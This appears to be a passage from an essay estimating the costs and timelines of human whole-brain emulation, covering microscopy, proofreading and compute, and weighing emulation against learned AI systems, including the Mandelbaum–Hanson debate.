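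| Item | Estimate for one human brain | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging with electron microscopes | 190,000–380,000 microscope-years, roughly $100 billion | Time follows from existing machines; cost is very rough |
| Imaging with expansion microscopy | 16,000 microscope-years, roughly $4 billion | Assumes an instrument that nobody has built |
| Proofreading by hand | 300 billion hours | Based on one small sample; software should remove most of it |
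| Measuring update rules | $100 million to $10 billion | Little more than a guess |
| Emulating a mouse first | About $1 billion | An expert's order of magnitude |
| Running one copy at normal speed | $20,000–80,000 an hour | Calculated, never tested |

The electron microscope figure is easy to check. A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, and to follow its thinnest fibres a microscope records it as cubes 10 nanometres wide, called voxels:

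1,200 cm³ ÷ (10 nm)³ = 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels

A fast microscope records about 200 million voxels a second, so a single machine would need

1.2 × 10²¹ ÷ (2 × 10⁸ per second) = 6 × 10¹² seconds

or about 190,000 years. At 100 million voxels a second it would take twice as long. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a separate estimate that 30,000 microscopes could finish in a decade, which comes to 300,000 microscope-years and falls within the same range.

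The cost is much less certain. If each microscope lasts four years, 190,000 microscope-years require 47,500 machines. Each costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and maintenance roughly doubles that, so the total could be from $48 billion to $950 billion. The sceptic's figure of $100 billion is near the bottom of this range.

Expansion microscopy could be far cheaper. Researchers infuse the tissue with a gel that swells in water until a light microscope can resolve the synapses. A method called LICONN expands tissue 16-fold and resolves details about 20 nanometres across, but it took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that speed, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. A microscope called ExA-SPIM, which costs at most $250,000, records voxels 56 times as fast, but far too coarsely to trace every neuron. The sceptic gets 16,000 microscope-years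 by dividing 900,000 by 56, as if one instrument had both LICONN's resolution and ExA-SPIM's speed. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a new lens that should narrow the gap between the two. They also warn that tissue distorts when it swells and that nobody has expanded anything close to a whole human brain.

Another advantage of the method is that fluorescent labels can show which receptor proteins a synapse contains, which would help to set parameters that an electron microscope image doesn't reveal. But each further round of labels means imaging the tissue again, so a scan with three rounds could cost about three times as much. The sceptic divides the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, each needing about an hour and a half of handling, which would keep roughly 1,000 people busy for a year.

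### Proofreading, experiments and computers

Software makes mistakes when it traces neurons, and correcting them has cost more than everything else. In a reconstruction of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, expert reviewers needed over 3.5 hours to correct each neuron, and the first release included only 104 corrected cells. At that rate, correcting the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work by about 150 million people.

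Proofreading costs are falling fastest. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google Research, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold, but a human brain would still need nearly 4 billion hours of it. He says the total cost per neuron must drop to about one cent before a human wiring map costs a billion dollars. For rodents, proofreading alone now costs about $1,000 per neuron. Another approach gives each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins so that software can tell neighbouring fibres apart. In one mouse experiment, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate.

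The sceptic estimates that measuring the update rules by growing, stimulating and examining neurons in a dish would cost $30 to $100 per neuron. A million measurements might be enough, which would cost about $100 million, but a hundred million might be necessary, which would cost $5–10 billion. Simulating the chemistry of a synapse instead would cost between $20,000 and $2 million per measurement with current methods, though better algorithms could reduce that.

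Builders would want to succeed with smaller animals first, because they can't scan the same brain twice. Schons thinks a serious attempt to emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, would cost about $100 million, and the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about ten times as much.

Finally, running the emulation requires enough memory to store its synapses. At about 20 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 3.4 petabytes. An H100, a processor widely used for AI, holds 80 gigabytes, so the synapses alone would fill more than 42,000 of them. The sceptic's central estimate is only 20,000 because the sceptic assumes that builders can delete many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain model. The sceptic also assumes that the program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Updating every synapse 10,000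 times a second would take at least 400,000 processors, most of which would be waiting for data.

Renting 20,000 processors at $2 an hour each costs $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. Cloning would spread the cost of the scan over many copies, but each copy running at the same time would need its own processors.

The closest existing test, a simulation from Fudan University in China, had 86 billion simplified neurons but only 47.8 trillion synapses, with wiring inferred from MRI scans. It used about 14,000 older processors and ran 65 to 119 times slower than a living brain.

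### Who expects an emulation, and when

In 2014, Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, put the chance of whole-brain emulation by 2064 at 50 per cent, according to *Everything and More*. He based this on a model that repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen assumptions. He was already one of the field's best-known advocates.

In 2026, Schons estimated that a fly or fish brain could be emulated in three to eight years, a mouse brain in the 2030s, and a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars. He called these figures optimistic and added that human emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer, possibly until the late 2090s. His budget also depends on falling prices, since he estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices.

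In May 2026 an Allen Institute article described human emulation as probably a few decades away and repeated the estimate of three to eight years for a fly or fish. This is weak confirmation of Schons's forecast, because the article is about the report he led, which one of the institute's researchers helped write. The institute also maps brains, so it stands to gain from investment in the field.

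Eon Systems, the startup with the simulated fly, has a much shorter timeline. In March 2026 The Decoder reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, with a human brain as its long-term goal. Eon has to attract investors, and its date is hard to reconcile with the state of brain mapping. The American government's programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and even Schons expects a full map to take about five years. To finish a mouse model by early 2028, Eon would probably have to guess most of the wiring.

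Even Schons's optimistic forecast puts the first emulation in the late 2040s, when a child born in 2026 will be in her early twenties. On that timeline, producing the first emulation will take about as long as raising a person. Copying might save time from the second emulation onwards, when the rules are known and the microscopes already exist.

### The lead of learned systems

In late 2026 people already pay for learned systems that write programs, analyse documents and answer technical questions, and developers release stronger versions every few months. Investment in AI runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues think that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

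Training is also expensive, but it produces a working system within months. Renting 100,000 H100s for 100 days at $2 an hour each would cost $480 million, not counting staff and failed experiments. The same amount of processor time would run one emulation for 500 days, but the brain would have to be scanned first, at additional cost.

The difference is even greater once training is over. A language model uses about 3,000 tokens, the word fragments developers charge by, to write a 2,000-word memo. At $30 per million tokens, that costs 9 cents. An emulated expert who spent three hours on the same memo would cost $120,000. The model's memo may be worse, and the model may also use many more tokens while working out what to write, but a hundred times as many would still cost only $9.

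The figures show that emulation is not currently the cheaper or quicker way to get intellectual work done. They do not prove that learned systems will match people at everything. The sceptic expects this to happen within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, but that is a personal forecast.

### Learning from half a brain

Some opponents of emulation research think it would speed up the development of learned systems long before it produced an emulation. Neuroscience advances unevenly because some parts of the brain are easier to reach and some processes are easier to record. Researchers might therefore discover how one kind of neuron learns, decades before they can emulate a person. That discovery could be enough to improve an artificial network, and AI companies have the staff and computers to exploit it. If advanced AI is dangerous, as these opponents believe, emulation research does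 harm until it produces an emulation.

Copying the brain without studying how it works may not avoid this, because a method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex, which someone else could then train. Defenders of emulation could leave out the update rules, but the resulting frozen emulation couldn't learn and would be much less useful. Working in secret would be difficult for a project that needs thousands of microscopes and many years.

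History suggests that the effect may be small. The idea of an artificial neural network came from biology, but neuroscience contributed little to the method that calculates how to adjust the weights, or to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The sceptic estimates that neuroscience accounts for about 3 per cent of progress in AI, and that $100 million for emulation would be about 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. The money would then bring advanced AI closer by

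0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

Opponents reply that neuroscience has contributed little to AI because it hasn't yet got very far. The calculation doesn't fully refute this, because an average of past contributions can't rule out one important discovery. But opponents also have to explain why stopping emulation research would prevent that discovery. Scientists at Flourish, a company the opponents themselves mention, are already looking for the brain's core algorithm in order to build AI, and the company has a reported $500 million.

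### Mandelbaum and Hanson on superintelligence

Superintelligence means intelligence far beyond that of any human. Emulation might lead to it indirectly, if builders made many copies of a capable mind and had them work on designing a better one. Eric Mandelbaum's *Everything and More* argues that this route is no more promising than other speculative ones.

He says emulation appeals to futurists because engineers could copy a brain without understanding it, and could judge their progress by how much of the wiring they had mapped. But a map of the wiring leaves out chemicals such as serotonin, dopamine and testosterone, which affect mood and behaviour. A drug can make someone calm or excited without changing the wiring.

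Mandelbaum sees two possible explanations for this. The mind may depend on processes inside neurons, perhaps at the level of single molecules, in which case builders have to record and understand much more than they hoped. Or part of the mind, especially consciousness, may depend on living tissue itself. He suspects that wanting something involves feeling something, so a copy without feelings might have no motives. In that case, even a billion copies would be useless for research because they wouldn't want to do it.

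Robin Hanson answers in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that people have discussed for more than thirty years how much detail to scan inside neurons. Almost everyone expected to need more than the wiring, he says, and knew that more detail would mean a longer wait. He adds that Mandelbaum never examines the other routes to superintelligence, and so has no basis for ranking them. On motives, he makes the same point as he does about copied workers, that a successful emulation behaves like its source.

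Hanson is right that the need for more detail is an old point, but if mapping the wiring was never going to be enough, the share of the wiring mapped was never a good measure of progress. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom claimed that emulation had a well-defined goal, while AI researchers could not clearly tell how far they were from success. Today developers can test a learned system on useful work, and no one can yet say which molecules an emulation must include. This makes Mandelbaum's low ranking of emulation easier to defend now than when he wrote, though he doesn't give this reason himself.

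Hanson's economy of copied workers also depends on cheap computing. Running an emulation at normal speed would cost $40,000 per hour, about 200 times what a senior professional charges. The sceptic doubts that it could run much more than five times faster, because thousands of processors would have to exchange signals for every tenth of a millisecond of brain activity. A thousand copies would need 20 million H100s, half the world's supply of AI processors at the end of 2026, according to one forecast.

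### Work that advanced AI could not hurry

If machines reach human ability first, they might build the emulation. They could take over the proofreading, write the simulation software and choose the most informative experiments. Schons warns against expecting too much from this, because the work depends on handling tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast that can be done.

The sceptic estimates a minimum delay of around six months, assuming every step works the first time and somebody spends about $10 billion on equipment. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature, and preparing a human brain for the microscope takes several weeks. Between those steps, builders would have to scan and emulate mice until the results were convincing, which could mean repeating a cycle of about two months. A delay of more than a year is more likely, especially since errors in learning may take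 a long time to appear.

The sceptic estimates that spending $100 million before advanced AI arrives would save only about nine days afterwards, because the AI would redo most of the earlier research. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on guesses about the abilities of systems that don't yet exist.

A year is a short delay, except for anyone who hopes to use emulated people to supervise the first advanced AI. If machines capable of this work appeared in 2035, the same reasoning would put the first human emulation at around 2037, a decade before Schons's optimistic date. The argument therefore counts against emulation as a rival to learned systems, but it also implies that people now alive are more likely to see a human emulation.

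The order could also change if governments agreed to pause AI development for long enough that emulations arrived before AI advanced any further. The sceptic thinks there is only about a 1 per cent chance both that emulations would be useful for safety and that governments would make such an agreement.

### What an emulation could offer if it came second

A late emulation would still be useful to science. The Allen Institute hopes researchers could use a digital brain to run experiments they can't run on people, study Alzheimer's disease, addiction and other disorders, or screen new drugs. A language model can't replace an emulation for these purposes, however capable it is, because nothing in the model corresponds to the cells that a disease damages or a drug acts on. An accurate emulation of a mouse brain would already help to test treatments, so some of these benefits don't require a human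 one.

The institute also suggests that the brain's efficiency could guide the design of AI systems that use less energy and learn from less data. Researchers would still have to work out which features make the brain efficient, although a copy would make those features easier to study.

Others value emulations because they would have human values from the start. Schons began his research with this hope but is now less sure of it, given how quickly AI is developing. The sceptic points out that researchers can already study the values of living people without destroying their brains, and that an inaccurate emulation might behave like someone drunk or insane. But a faithful emulation could let researchers restart the same person from the same moment and see how a different argument changes that person's mind, which is impossible with a survey.

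Learned systems came first, but that doesn't matter to someone who wants to be preserved, because those systems don't contain that person's memories. But Schons's dates are for emulating a generic brain, and he considers transferring a particular person even more speculative.
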